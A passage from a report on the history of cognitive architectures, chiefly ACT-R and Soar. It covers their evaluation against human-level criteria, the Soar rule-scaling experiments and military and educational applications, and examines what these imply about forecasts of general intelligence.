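| Natural language | Is it ready to take a language test? | Worse | Better |
| Consciousness | Can it explain what phenomena such as subliminal perception are for? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Can it learn in all the ways people do? | Better | Better |
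| Development | Can it explain how children's abilities change? | Worse | Better |
| Evolution | Does it relate to human evolution and to other species? | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Do its parts map fully onto brain processes? | Worse | Best |

The grades show where ACT-R needed the most work, but not how much it needed. The number of each grade was fixed, so even a nearly finished theory would get one "worst", and a hopeless one would get a "best". Repeating the test ten years later would have produced the same number of each grade, however much ACT-R had improved.

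In their comments, they called ACT-R's treatment of language "fragmentary". It had separate models of parsing, word endings and metaphor, but no theory of how people hear or produce speech. They did not know whether the architecture could process language as fast as people do. They gave connectionism a higher grade for language, but said its models were "hardly ready to take the SAT", the American college admissions test.

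ACT-R had never worked with a store of knowledge close to human size. The largest attempt loaded WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, as more than 400,000 facts, and nobody had yet analysed how well it worked. The demonstrations of inference and analogy were small, and Anderson and Lebiere would not have been surprised if Jerry Fodor, who doubted that any current theory could explain such abilities, found them unconvincing. ACT-R models could drive a simulated car and direct simulated air traffic, but most pursued a single goal and had trouble with interruptions. ACT-R had no models of deductive reasoning and no adequate mechanisms for recognising objects, mental imagery, emotion or motivation.

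ACT-R's best result was on timing, a success for psychology. Every step in a model takes a specified time, and undergraduates in Anderson and Lebiere's classes were building models that predicted people's actual response times without adjusting any numbers to fit the data. ACT-R cannot remember a long list of digits read out at one per second, or add and multiply at the same time as fast as it can do either alone. Anderson and Lebiere counted these limits as successes because people have them too, though an engineer trying to build the most capable machine would want to remove them.

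### What they expected to come next

Anderson and Lebiere did not estimate how long it would take to close the gaps, but they did describe the kind of work involved. They thought language and child development would mostly require applying ACT-R to more cases, since the applications so far had not changed the architecture much. Adding modules for seeing and moving, however, had led the group to redesign the parts that handle goals and memory as well. Anderson and Lebiere suspected that fitting ACT-R to the brain would force equally deep changes.

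This was more cautious than the Soar group's 1987 expectation that most missing abilities would need no major extension. Anderson and Lebiere had already seen one addition force a redesign. They did not think the remaining gaps reflected a fundamental flaw in the theory, but accepted that such a flaw was possible until someone had filled the gaps.

They also predicted that, once scientists understood how people combine knowledge, the mechanism would "turn out to involve symbols more or less in the sense Newell intended". They would not have been surprised if connectionists who took the twelve criteria seriously ended up with something more like ACT-R.

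### Objections and replies

The journal published the article with commentaries by other researchers and a reply. McClelland and three colleagues made the opposite prediction about how progress would come. They thought that symbolic theories were improving because they kept borrowing from connectionism, and that borrowing more was the most likely way to fix the theories' remaining faults.

Their example was an ACT-R model of how children learn the English past tense. The model starts by recalling past tenses it has encountered or by copying a similar verb, as in "live" and "lived". From this it learns the general rule, applies it too widely, and gradually recovers as its memory of the exceptions gets stronger. But only one rule can act at a time, so the model treats each verb as either regular or an exception. McClelland and his colleagues pointed out that 59% of the exceptions end in a "d"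 or "t" sound, as "kept" does. Unlike this model, a network can use what it has learned about regular verbs to help produce "kept". Anderson and Lebiere accepted that the model's treatment of sound was not detailed enough, and described newer work that they thought would let ACT-R account for the pattern.

The same commentators doubted the strategy of covering twelve criteria at once. In their experience, studying where a model fails in one narrow area had led to new principles that a researcher content with a rough fit would have missed. Anderson and Lebiere replied that it was not yet clear which strategy was better, but that theories built separately might never fit together. Their strategy is reasonable if the aim is one system that does everything, but it means accepting rough models for a long time.

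Asim Roy and Paul Verschure raised the problem of how much the programmer supplies, which is the one most relevant to general intelligence. Roy proposed that a theory should fail outright if its models need any input that a human brain doesn't get from its parents or its surroundings. Verschure objected that ACT-R recombines knowledge it has already been given. Anderson and Lebiere replied that connectionist models failed this standard too, but conceded that ACT-R compared worst with them on this point, because a modeller had to specify more before learning could begin. They called a system that constructs itself from experience "one of the holy grails", and made getting closer to it a major goal. Their concession is better evidence than any of the grades of how far ACT-R was from general intelligence, because a system that needs an expert to prepare it for each task cannot learn the full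 range of tasks by itself.

Prasad Tadepalli questioned whether anyone can test an architecture. He argued that one resembles a programming language, and that a good program is no evidence for the language it was written in. Richard Young, another commentator, had a partial answer, which was to check whether an architecture does easily what people do easily, with little forcing by the modeller. Anderson and Lebiere preferred this test to their own criterion for flexible behaviour, though they noted that Young had not yet defined it exactly.

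Yingrui Yang and Selmer Bringsjord rejected the whole project. They compared it to David Hilbert's plan to settle all mathematical questions with one formal system, which Kurt Gödel showed to be impossible in 1931. After decades of work, they wrote, no program could converse as well as a toddler, yet Anderson and Lebiere were "confidently pressing on", much as Simon had in 1956. They concluded that the mind must do something beyond ordinary computation. Anderson and Lebiere answered that their critics, unlike Gödel, had nothing close to a proof. They were right about that, since slow progress doesn't show that a goal is impossible. But they did not dispute the toddler comparison, which was a fair measure of how far the field still had to go.

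Other commentators wanted a longer list of criteria or a different rival to compare with ACT-R. David Spurrett asked for a criterion about having a body, noting that ACT-R's driving models receive no physical feedback from the road. Petros Gelepithis wanted criteria for emotion, creativity and social life. Ron Sun and Stephen Grossberg complained that classical connectionism was too narrow to represent neural networks. Anderson and Lebiere agreed with much of this. They recalled a favourite remark of Herbert Simon's that people who only want to know whether a theory is wrong can go home now, because the useful question is how it is wrong and how to improve it.

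### Why there is no date

Anderson and Lebiere gave no year for a generally intelligent machine, either in the article's conclusion or in their reply, because their aim was different, not because they were pessimistic. They explicitly left AI programs out of the test. They explained that they were not assessing Deep Blue as a theory of human chess, but that such a theory ought to be able to play the game, "at least in principle, if not in practice". Someone building an AI program needs it to play in practice. The optimism in the title of their reply, "Optimism for the future of unified theories", was about psychology.

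| Statement | Kind | Date | Route | Conditions | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson on small units, 1996 | Implied expectation | None | Gaining and tuning facts and rules | None | The claim depends on working out the details |
| Anderson and Lebiere on ACT-R's gaps, 2003 | Implied expectation | None | More applications, with redesign where needed | The new mechanisms fit the theory | They may turn out not to fit |
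| Anderson and Lebiere on symbols, 2003 | Prediction about psychology | None | Understanding how people combine knowledge | None | "More or less", and some surprises |
| Anderson and Lebiere on a mature psychology, 2003 | Conditional forecast about psychology | None | Judging theories by many criteria | Researchers of all schools take part | None |

### The 2007 book

Anderson (2007) took the title of his next major book, *How can the human mind occur in the physical universe?*, from Newell's last lecture. Newell said on 4 December 1991 that his own question was "how can the human mind occur in the physical universe" (quoted in Raley, 2015). Anderson offered an answer drawn from the study of the brain and behaviour.

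Anderson does claim in the book that "running ACT-R models are conscious". He had come to think that consciousness is the content of the buffers, the small stores through which ACT-R's modules share information. In 2003 he and Lebiere had tended to regard consciousness as a by-product with no function, and had graded ACT-R "worse" on it. The new claim implied nothing about a model's ability, because by this definition even a model that can only solve simple equations is conscious while it runs.

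## Experiments on whether Soar could keep learning

Anderson thought that a mind grows by gaining many small units of knowledge. Soar's builders had a similar hope for their own system, in which the units were rules learned by chunking, and they tested it. If chunking works for every kind of knowledge, an agent that keeps meeting new problems should keep improving without being redesigned. The subtitle of *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) calls chunking "a general learning mechanism".

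By 1987, according to Laird and colleagues, Soar was learning on every task it performed, and they had studied this closely in the eight puzzle, tic-tac-toe and the computer-configuration task. A rule that Soar learned early in a problem could help later in the same problem or in a related one. Some rules combined several moves into one. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, still called the generality of chunking, Soar's learning mechanism, a "central hypothesis" of the project. The hypothesis could fail if chunking could not turn some kinds of knowledge into rules, or if Soar became too slow as it accumulated rules.

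### Learning a fact

Chunking most naturally produces shortcuts, which causes trouble when the agent has to learn something from a teacher. Suppose the teacher says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. If Soar copies the answer out of the sentence, chunking traces the answer back to the sentence and makes the sentence part of the new rule's condition. The rule then amounts to "if someone says the capital is Canberra, then the capital is Canberra", so it doesn't help Soar answer when someone asks for the capital the next day.

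The group's solution was data chunking. Soar builds possible answers from pieces it already knows, such as letters or familiar words, and uses the teacher's sentence only to choose among them. Chunking at that time left out knowledge that only guided a search, on the theory that it affected how fast Soar found a result but not whether the result was right. The rule Soar learns therefore leaves out the sentence and connects the question directly to the answer. Rosenbloom (2025), in *In Search of Insight*, recalls that the idea came from studying major gaps in Soar's ability to learn and remember facts, and that it "surprisingly didn't require adding new architectural mechanisms".

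This was a success for the hypothesis, but the method was awkward. The agent had to search for something a teacher had just told it, and a programmer had to set up the search. The method also worked only because chunking did not take account of the teacher's sentence, which was the agent's only evidence for the answer. Rosenbloom says that new declarative memories, with their own ways of learning, eventually superseded data chunking in Soar. A separate memory can store a fact without any search. Chunking could learn facts, but Soar's builders ended up preferring to add separate learning mechanisms, which a fully general learner would have made unnecessary.

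### Rules that cost more than they save

A learned rule saves steps, but Soar also has to keep checking whether the rule applies. Tambe and colleagues measured both effects on eight small tasks. Learning reduced the number of actions in every task, by factors of 5 to 14. But in four of them, each action took so much longer that Soar gained nothing or ended up slower. The worst case was a number puzzle called the magic square. After learning only five rules, Soar needed less than a sixth as many actions, but each took 25 times as long, so checking rules took about four times as long overall.

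Their example of finding a route across a grid shows how one rule can do this. Soar solves a problem whose goal is four steps away, and learns the rule that if a path of four connected points leads to the goal, it should take the first step along that path. To check the rule, the matcher (the part of Soar that compares rules with working memory) follows every path of four steps from the current point. With four neighbours at each point, that makes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches. The original problem solving needed only four partial matches per step. The matcher cannot use Soar's knowledge to skip unpromising paths, because it must find every match. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the length of the rule.

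Tambe and colleagues proposed preventing such rules by restricting how programmers describe a task. The programmer gives each neighbour of a point its own label, such as "up" or "right", instead of listing the neighbours as an unordered set. The learned rule then describes one route, such as up, right, up, right, and takes only four partial matches to check. But Soar needs 25 of these rules to cover what the single slow rule covered. The trade was usually worthwhile. In the eight puzzle, learning had increased the running time from 29 seconds to 35. With the restricted descriptions, learning cut it from 27 seconds to 9, even though Soar learned 86 rules instead of 11.

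Tambe and colleagues found only these four tasks, among several dozen in Soar's history, that produced rules requiring excessive computation. They still considered the problem serious because they wanted Soar to be capable of "autonomous existence", with no programmer to delete bad rules. The restriction protected such a system only if someone had already described its tasks in the right form. Converting the computer-configuration program took two days, and they warned that other programs could be harder. Six years later, Kim and Rosenbloom (1996) were still identifying new reasons why rules could require so much computation.

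Even if each rule took little computation, a very large number of them could still slow Soar down. In the grid experiment, 142 restricted rules roughly doubled the time per action. Tambe and colleagues speculated that parallel computers could offset this slowdown. They also pointed out that an agent with a finite lifetime, learning at a steady rate, would only ever have a finite number of rules.

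### Ten thousand rules

Many researchers in machine learning expected the computation needed for matching rules to cancel out the gains from learning. Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992) tested this on Dispatcher-Soar, a program that Robert Doorenbos and others had built to study how AI systems could use databases. It had to get a message to a group of people, such as everyone in marketing on a certain project, in an imaginary organisation of 61 people. The program could contact only a few of them directly, so it had to query an outside database to find out who could pass the message on.

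Dispatcher-Soar began with 1,819 rules and learned another 10,112 while solving 200 randomly generated problems. It learned them at a steady rate of one for every 6.3 decisions. At intervals, the researchers gave it ten separate test problems. By the end it solved these in about a seventh as many decisions as at the start, and most of the improvement came early. Only 10.3% of the learned rules ever helped with a later problem, though this somewhat understates their value because rules from the last few problems had little chance to help.

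The number of partial matches per decision, the usual measure of matching effort, did not rise. This supported the hypothesis, though the researchers could not explain it. But decisions still slowed over the run, from 1.28 seconds each to 1.75. Doorenbos's later work suggests that the slowdown came from checks that failed to produce a partial match. The usual measure leaves these out, and large systems turned out to make an enormous number of them.

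### More than 100,000 rules

Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale with seven Soar programs, including Dispatcher. Several people had written the programs for different purposes, and none had designed them to learn many rules. Each program learned more than 100,000 rules. With Soar's existing matcher, the time to process one change in working memory rose roughly tenfold as the number of rules grew from 10,000 to 100,000.

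Earlier studies of hand-written programs had shown no sign of this problem. In those programs, a change to working memory affected only 20 or 30 rules, however many the program had, because programmers tend to write small groups of rules for separate subproblems. Learned rules have much more in common. In one of the seven programs, every learned rule checked that Soar was currently trying to make a prediction, so this fact affected all of them. When each program had 100,000 rules, an average change affected about 10,000.

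Nearly all of the resulting work was useless. The matcher tests a rule by combining two lists: the partial matches for its earlier conditions and the facts that fit its next condition. If one list is empty, adding to the other can't produce a match, but the old matcher checked anyway. On average, each change set off about 6,300 of these pointless checks and only 14 that had any chance of succeeding. Doorenbos's new matcher disconnects a check while one of its lists is empty and reconnects it when an item is added to that list. This reduced the pointless checks to about one for every two changes, and matching became 44 to 225 times faster.

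The table gives the total time each program took on a set of test problems.

| Program | What it learned from | Learned rules | Old matcher, seconds before and after learning | New matcher, seconds before and after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler | 300 random circuit boards | 105,015 | 805 → 1,641 | 756 → 175 |
| Dispatcher | 6,550 random messages and a database | 113,938 | 2,330 → 3,253 | 1,950 → 574 |
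| Merle | 160 random orders for car windshields | 105,699 | 1,256 → 13,278 | 959 → 624 |
| Radar | 7,500 random aircraft descriptions, with answers | 105,207 | 41 → 1,614 | 32 → 153 |
| SCA-Fixed | 200,000 random objects to classify, with answers | 154,251 | 55 → 2,678 | 55 → 67 |
| SCA-Random | 120,000 random objects to classify, with answers | 119,902 | 57 → 2,254 | 55 → 113 |
| Sched | 3,000 random job lists and a supervisor's advice | 116,968 | 343 → 5,531 | 276 → 214 |

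Learning made all seven programs slower with the old matcher, but with the new one it sped up the four whose learning was meant to save time. The other three learned in order to classify things more accurately, so a modest slowdown was acceptable. Assembler's result is less impressive than it looks, because it was tested on boards it had already assembled during training.

Doorenbos also ran SCA-Fixed until it had more than a million rules, and matching did not become significantly slower. In 1991, Rosenbloom and colleagues had forecast that Soar's limit of thousands of rules might rise by several orders of magnitude. Four years later it had risen by two or three, at least for this program, so the forecast was largely correct. Much of the increase came from better matching, one of the methods they had named, and it was achieved on a single processor, without the parallel computers that Tambe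 and colleagues had been counting on.

Doorenbos claimed only a partial solution. SCA-Random still slowed down in proportion to the number of rules it added, though it would take about 350,000 more to double the matching time. A single badly formed rule could still slow matching severely. The thesis conjectures that no algorithm can guarantee fast matching if rules can test any combination of features. It does not address very large working memories, which would matter for an agent following events in the real world.

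### How many rules a person might learn

A million rules sounds like a lot, but it is small beside what Newell's theory implies for a human being. *Soar (A. Newell et al.)*, a summary of the theory on a website about instructional design, gives the average rate of learning as 0.5 chunks a second. The rest of the calculation is this report's own arithmetic, not Newell's. A person who is awake for 16 hours a day would learn:

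- 0.5 × 57,600 seconds = 28,800 chunks a day
- 28,800 × 365 = about 10.5 million a year
- 10.5 million × 20 = about 210 million in twenty years

The rate is second-hand, but other figures from the Soar group provide a rough check. Rosenbloom and colleagues estimated that the simplest deliberate human choices take roughly a tenth of a second each. If people also formed one chunk every 6.3 decisions, as Dispatcher-Soar did, they would learn about 1.6 chunks a second, or some 670 million in twenty years. But Dispatcher-Soar spent all its time on new problems, whereas people spend much of the day on routine activities that cause few impasses. A rate of 0.5 chunks a second is therefore believable, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

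On the lower estimate, the 154,251 rules in SCA-Fixed's main run correspond to a little over five days of human learning, and its million rules to about five weeks. Twenty years of human learning would produce about 210 times as many rules as the largest set Doorenbos tested. The programs' rules were also far less varied than a person's would be. SCA-Fixed learned only to sort objects with twelve features into twelve classes.

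### Where the knowledge came from

Doorenbos showed that Soar could use a very large number of rules quickly. To become generally intelligent, a system also has to get the right knowledge into those rules, and the experiments made this easy because random generators supplied as many problems as the programs could solve, often with the correct answers attached. Assembler learned over 100,000 rules because Doorenbos gave it 300 boards with 50 slots each, and many of its rules applied only to one slot on one board. The number of rules in these experiments is a better measure of how long Doorenbos kept supplying problems than of how much the programs understood.

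Dispatcher-Soar's rules, for example, came from two sources. About 62% of its first 10,112 rules helped it choose a method or carry out a step, and these mostly saved it from repeating work it already knew how to do. The other 38% were answers it had memorised from the database, which were new to Dispatcher-Soar but had to be entered by somebody first. After 200 problems it still had to look things up, so it had more to learn. But however efficient its matcher became, it could never learn anything about the organisation that was neither in the database nor derivable from it.

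An agent in the real world has no such database for most of what it needs to know. It would have to learn by observing, reading, talking to people and trying things out, the areas where Soar was weakest. For the large flight-simulation project of the 1990s, Soar's builders wrote the agents' rules by hand. A faster matcher can help an agent keep learning, since an agent that slows down with every lesson can't learn for long, but it does not help the agent understand a book.

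### What a scaling test could say about a date

With the old matcher and 100,000 rules, Dispatcher took about 4 milliseconds to process each change in working memory. At the same rate of growth, 210 million rules would push this to more than eight seconds, and a single decision involves many changes. If matching had remained this slow, anyone who expected a machine to need a human-sized store of rules would have had good reason to expect a long wait for computers thousands of times faster or a better way to match rules.

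Doorenbos found the better idea, which removed this reason for pessimism. But to predict a year from these results, a forecaster would also need to know how many rules general intelligence takes, how quickly a machine can acquire them outside a laboratory, and whether an architecture with enough rules would be generally intelligent. The experiments measured none of these, so two researchers who accepted every number in Doorenbos's thesis could still disagree by decades about when general intelligence would arrive.

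Doorenbos and colleagues ended their 1992 paper with questions rather than a prediction. They asked whether a learning system could have 100,000 rules, why the rate of learning stayed constant, and why later rules were less useful than earlier ones. None of the questions was about when such a system would know enough to be generally intelligent.

| Statement | Kind | Date | Route | Conditions | Hedge |
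|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tambe and colleagues on chunking, 1990 | Implied expectation | None | One learning mechanism for everything | Learned rules stay cheap to match | "Hypothesis" |
| Tambe and colleagues on many cheap rules, 1990 | Technical prediction | None | Parallel computers | The agent learns at a steady rate for a finite time | "We speculate" |
| Doorenbos and colleagues on larger rule sets, 1992 | Technical prediction | None | Running Dispatcher-Soar and other programs for longer | None | "Initial exploration" |

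## Funded plans and the systems they produced

Funded plans are more likely than published experiments to contain dates, because sponsors usually want to know what they will get and by when. The US military paid for much of the applied work on Soar and ACT-R, and its plans set deadlines for a training exercise, for software and for the phases of a research programme. None of the plans described below set a deadline for general intelligence.

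### Automated pilots for a simulated war

From 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, worked on a synthetic battlefield, a network of simulators in which forces could train, rehearse missions and try out weapons more cheaply and safely than in the field. According to *Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield*, one goal of DARPA's Synthetic Theater of War project was to field several thousand simulated entities, such as aircraft and vehicles, in a single exercise in 1997. Staffing such an exercise with people would have been very expensive, so DARPA paid the Soar groups at Michigan and the University of Southern California to build simulated pilots that could fly without human control.

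In 1992, the researchers set out to build automated pilots that were indistinguishable from human ones, because trainees who can recognise an automated opponent soon learn to exploit its habits. They wanted the pilots to plan and react in real time, adapt to unexpected situations, learn from experience and have the same mental limits as people.

The Michigan group's system for aeroplanes, TacAir-Soar, used impasses to break a mission into steps. When an agent decided to intercept an enemy aircraft, for example, rules in a subgoal proposed smaller actions, such as closing the distance, choosing a missile and steering until the radar locked on. If the enemy suddenly turned away, those rules stopped matching and others proposed something more suitable. The agent therefore didn't need a complete plan before it acted.

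The exercise took place in October 1997. Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* that it ran for 48 continuous hours and that TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft, with roughly 700 missions scheduled. The system could carry out most types of mission that the US military flies with such aircraft, coordinate with people, and take new orders in flight. By 1999 a naval air station and an Air Force laboratory were using it, and some of its builders had started a company, Soar Technology, to bring the agents into wider military use.

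Military experts judged the Soar pilots by their manoeuvres, use of weapons and radio messages, and counted the behaviour as correct if it fitted a plan that a human expert might plausibly follow. This standard is sensible for a training exercise, but it cannot show that the program reaches its decisions the way a human pilot does. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), a review of such models for the US Department of Defense, found that the Soar pilots competed "favorably with human pilots". It also warned that most tests of complete models in the field relied on expert opinion instead of data on human performance.

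The original target included learning, but the pilots had not yet run with it switched on. The review described them as "very large expert systems". All their knowledge of flying and fighting came from more than 5,000 rules that people had written.

The 1999 article has six authors. If all six spent half their time on the rules for five years, the work took 15 person-years. That is about 350 rules per person-year, or between one and two per working day, including the time needed to consult pilots and test the result. At that pace, one person would need more than 140 years to write 50,000 rules, a number in the range Anderson cited for language alone. The true staffing may have differed by a factor of two or three, but writing a whole mind by hand would still take an enormous amount of labour.

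### Helicopters and their commander

For the same project, the group in southern California built a simulated company of attack helicopters, with agents for the pilots and a command agent that planned for the whole company. The pilot agents turned out to need separate knowledge about how to act as a team. In an early run that Milind Tambe later described, the company waited while one scout flew ahead to look for the enemy. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the others kept waiting for its report because the programmers had not told them what to do if it never came back.

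Tambe wrote general rules about teamwork instead of adding one rule for crashed scouts and another for every similar accident. For example, an agent that learns the team's goal has become impossible should tell the others. Tambe later reused many of these rules for players in simulated soccer. This is some of the better evidence that knowledge written for a Soar agent in one field could help in another, though people still had to write the rules and connect them to the new task.

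A later project, Helo-Soar, had the "ultimate goal" of providing an automated wingman that would fly in a team with human pilots in a simulator. Its builders started by encoding the Army's doctrine for particular helicopter missions.

### What a good automated pilot is evidence of

TacAir-Soar met its deadline and, unlike the puzzles and small demonstrations in the 1987 Soar paper, did a job that somebody needed. But its success is weak evidence about how close Soar was to general intelligence. Programmers had found out what pilots know and put it into a usable form, which a generally intelligent system would have to do for itself. The simulator also supplied facts such as positions and radar contacts as ready-made symbols, so the agents did not have to interpret what a pilot sees. TacAir-Soar also could not have taken on a different job, such as managing the airfield's kitchen, because it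 had no rules for cooking and no way to learn them by asking the cook.

Better evidence of progress towards breadth would be a fall in the work each new field requires. If the first field takes 5,000 new rules, the second 2,500 and the third 1,250, because each reuses earlier work, someone could extrapolate from that series. If every field takes about 5,000, covering a hundred fields takes a hundred times the work of covering one, however well each agent performs. The teamwork rules suggest the first pattern, but a warning from National Research Council reviewers suggests the second. Soar already had a language program, but the reviewers thought that adding it to a military agent would take more than new vocabulary, because Soar's theory ties the use of language closely to the task.

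The builders could reasonably reply that they were testing something else. Jones and colleagues wrote that the innovation was "primarily a matter of scale and integration". Other programs could already plan, follow orders or track a changing situation, but it was not known whether one architecture could do all of this at once, fast enough to keep up with events. In 1987 Soar had no contact with an outside environment, and ten years later it flew a simulated air force for two days. That removed a serious doubt about the architecture, but it left open where the knowledge for other tasks would come from.

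### The 1998 plan

The review came from a panel that the National Research Council, which advises the US government, set up for the Defense Modeling and Simulation Office. Richard Pew and Anne Mavor edited the review. The panel spent 18 months working out how military simulations could include realistic people and organisations. Military users had told the panel that existing models lacked the scope and realism they needed, and one complaint was that simulated forces were too predictable.

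The panel reviewed eleven architectures, including Soar and ACT-R. As a test case it imagined a tank platoon preparing a hurried defence. A realistic simulation of the crews would need to include attention, memory, learning, planning, decision-making and multitasking, as well as the effects of factors such as stress. The panel concluded that no existing architecture came close to covering all of this.

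Most ACT-R models performed small memory or problem-solving tasks, and the panel knew of none that worked with a system the modellers had not built themselves. It saw no reason in principle why ACT-R could not handle larger tasks. Soar had already handled such tasks. The panel's main doubt about Soar was whether its purely symbolic learning could fully reproduce, in realistic settings, the way people adjust to how often things happen.

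The panel then set out goals under three headings.

| Horizon | Goals for the architectures | Goals for the wider programme |
|---|---|---|
| Short term | Test existing models against human data, and add simple modules for perception, movement and multitasking | Collect data on human performance and set up a procedure for approving models |
| Intermediate term | Combine the best parts of different architectures, apply them to tasks such as tank warfare and compare the results | Analyse military tasks in more depth and fund sustained work in a few areas |
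| Long term | Keep testing and refining, and explore approaches that lead to "architectures as yet unconceived" | Support theory and basic research |

The panel attached no years to the three headings, though they look like a timetable, and it recommended starting on all three at once. It called the result a plan "for many years to come". The target was much narrower than general intelligence, since a simulated soldier that is convincing in a tank battle may be useless for anything else. Even for that target, the long-term part of the plan included a search for architectures that nobody had thought of.

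The panel thought that strengthening an existing architecture's weak areas would almost certainly bring gradual gains but could eventually run into the architecture's limits. It thought combining architectures might prove more fruitful. Researchers had recently joined Soar to the simulated eyes and hands of EPIC, an architecture designed for studying how people do two tasks at once. The combination predicted human performance as accurately as EPIC alone. The panel thought that borrowing tested parts in this way "promises to result in rapid progress", its most optimistic remark about pace.

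The panel was much less hopeful about a single architecture, thinking it "not likely, even in the future" that one would meet every modelling need. It was advising a customer who wanted many different products. An exercise with thousands of simulated soldiers requires models that need little computing power, while a cockpit designer may need one very detailed model of a pilot. A customer could need several kinds of model even if somebody had built a generally intelligent machine, so the panel's doubt was not necessarily a rejection of Newell's programme.

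Researchers carried out parts of the plan. *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures*, a 2005 book, describes a project in which separate teams modelled the same simplified air traffic control task and compared the results with human data. One team used ACT-R and another combined EPIC and Soar. This was close to the intermediate goal of comparing architectures on a shared task. But seven years after the panel's report, the book still urged developers of military simulations to "begin to draw more from cognitive, social, and organizational theory", so the advice had not yet changed ordinary practice much.

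### Tutors built on ACT

Anderson's theory reached many more people through schools than through the military. His group built tutoring programs, called cognitive tutors, on the idea that a skill consists of many small production rules. Programmers write the rules that a competent student would use and rules that produce common mistakes. When a student enters a step, the tutor searches for the rule that would produce it. It can then distinguish a correct step from a common mistake and give a suitable hint.

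The tutor also estimates the probability *p* that the student knows each rule. It allows for a chance *s* of slipping on a rule the student knows, and a chance *g* of guessing correctly without knowing it. After a correct step, the new estimate is:

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

For example, if *p* is 0.4, *s* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.2, one correct answer raises the estimate to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), which is 0.75. The tutor then raises the estimate a little more, since the student may have learned from the step itself. It keeps setting problems that use the rule until the estimate reaches a threshold, typically 0.95.

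By 1998 many schools used these tutors for mathematics and programming. The National Research Council wrote that they "reliably increase the math SAT scores of students by one standard deviation", but cited no study. A gain of that size would move an average student past 84% of the comparison group.

A later randomised trial found a much smaller effect. John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation assigned nearly 150 schools in seven US states either to use a complete algebra course built around the tutor or to carry on as before. Their results, published in 2014, showed no significant benefit in the first year. In the second year, students in the high schools that used the course scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The middle schools showed no significant gain. The trial used an algebra test instead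 of the SAT, so it did not directly test the panel's claim. But it was large and well controlled, so it is a better guide to the tutors' effect in ordinary schools.

A gain of 0.2 is still useful for a course that teaches a whole year of algebra. It also gives some support to Anderson's account of how people learn such skills. Like TacAir-Soar, it is weak evidence about general intelligence, because people had to analyse the subject and write the rules. The panel thought a cognitive tutor could teach any cognitive skill the military taught, but somebody would first have to build a tutor for each one.

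### Computer games as a route to human-level AI

In 2001 Laird and Michael van Lent argued in *AI Magazine* that computer games were the "killer application" for human-level AI, meaning the use that would make the research worth paying for. Few AI researchers were working on human-level systems at the time, and Laird and van Lent thought one obstacle was the lack of a suitable place to test them. Robots were expensive, and much of the effort went into getting them to see and move. Commercial games were cheap, their worlds were becoming more realistic, and game companies wanted more intelligent characters.

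Games would let researchers raise the difficulty in steps. A shooting game needs an enemy that can find its way around and anticipate an ambush. A character in a story might have to hold a conversation and remember what the player did an hour ago, and a teammate has to understand what the player is trying to do. A researcher could start with the enemy and add abilities until the characters needed most of the abilities people have.

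The argument extended what the Soar group had said about simulated battlefields. In the mid-1990s its members had described simulated worlds as a new laboratory for AI, and Laird already had students connecting Soar to commercial games. The argument had no sponsor or deadline. It was a case for where researchers should work and included no estimate of how long the work would take.

One weakness was its assumption that better games need more intelligent characters. A game company needs opponents that are fun to beat and easy to test, and short scripts can often provide them. An opponent that learns something unexpected after the game is on sale may be a nuisance. The other weakness was that a character can use information already stored in the game, such as the exact position of every wall, so a convincing character might need much less intelligence than a person playing the same role. Games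 were a good place to study many abilities together, but commercial pressure would not necessarily push the research towards generality.

### Laird's DARPA contract and "many years"

From September 2003 to September 2004, DARPA funded a Soar project at Michigan. *Research in Architectural Approaches to the Integration of Empirical, Analytic, and Episodic* (Laird, 2005), the final report, gives the original goal as making Soar easier to use, although the project's title referred to combining three kinds of learning. The project delivered a redesigned debugger, a tutorial of more than 40 pages, and new releases of Soar that fixed all its known crashes.

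Part of the work was merging the university's version of Soar with one that Soar Technology had developed. The team found that "much more work needed to be done than we originally expected", partly because they had not understood what the company had finished. Laird gave July 2005 as the completion date for the remaining work on Soar's interface and programming tools. The team knew Soar extremely well but still misjudged the effort of merging two versions of it. Any date they gave for general intelligence, which involved far more unknowns, would have been very uncertain.

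The same report contains one of the few direct remarks by a Soar founder about how long human-level AI might take. In the draft first chapter of a book, attached as an appendix, Laird wrote that "completely autonomous robots or androids may be the ultimate in human-level AI", but that "we don't expect to see them for many years". He thought systems with a much broader range of abilities than existing ones might be possible in the meantime, though not at human level in every respect. He gave the automated participants in military exercises as an example of existing systems.

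This is a loose forecast. "Many years" rules out 2007 and probably 2010, but it is compatible with 2025 or 2100. The forecast also refers to complete robots, which need good bodies as well as good minds, so Laird might have expected a disembodied system sooner. Still, Laird, who led the Soar project, was not telling DARPA that human-level machines were close.

Laird also complained in the chapter that most AI researchers had spent the previous thirty years on special-purpose methods and had given up on general human-level AI. If so, part of the delay came from too few people working on the problem, and more funding might have shortened it, though he did not say by how much.

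### DARPA's test for a brain-like machine

DARPA soon began a more ambitious programme, Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures. Its first phase ran from September 2005 to about October 2006 and paid several teams to design architectures based on psychology and neuroscience. In a second phase, from spring 2007, teams were to turn the designs into agents that would act in a virtual world.

Unlike the earlier plans, the programme included a proposed test of breadth. The evaluators, among them the psychologist Shane Mueller, designed it in three parts. The first, the challenge scenarios, would require an agent to combine several abilities to complete tasks in the virtual world, such as searching for objects. The second, the "cognitive decathlon", was a set of simpler tasks in areas such as recognising objects, finding the way, controlling movement and learning words. The third would compare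 the agent's workings with those of the brain. The evaluators set the required abilities at roughly the level of a two-year-old child.

This was a much better target than "the full range of tasks", because an outsider could check whether an agent had reached it. Requiring one agent for the whole decathlon would also have prevented teams from building a separate program for each event. But a team that knew the events in advance could write knowledge for all of them, so the test would also have needed unfamiliar tasks to show that an agent could learn something its builders had not prepared for.

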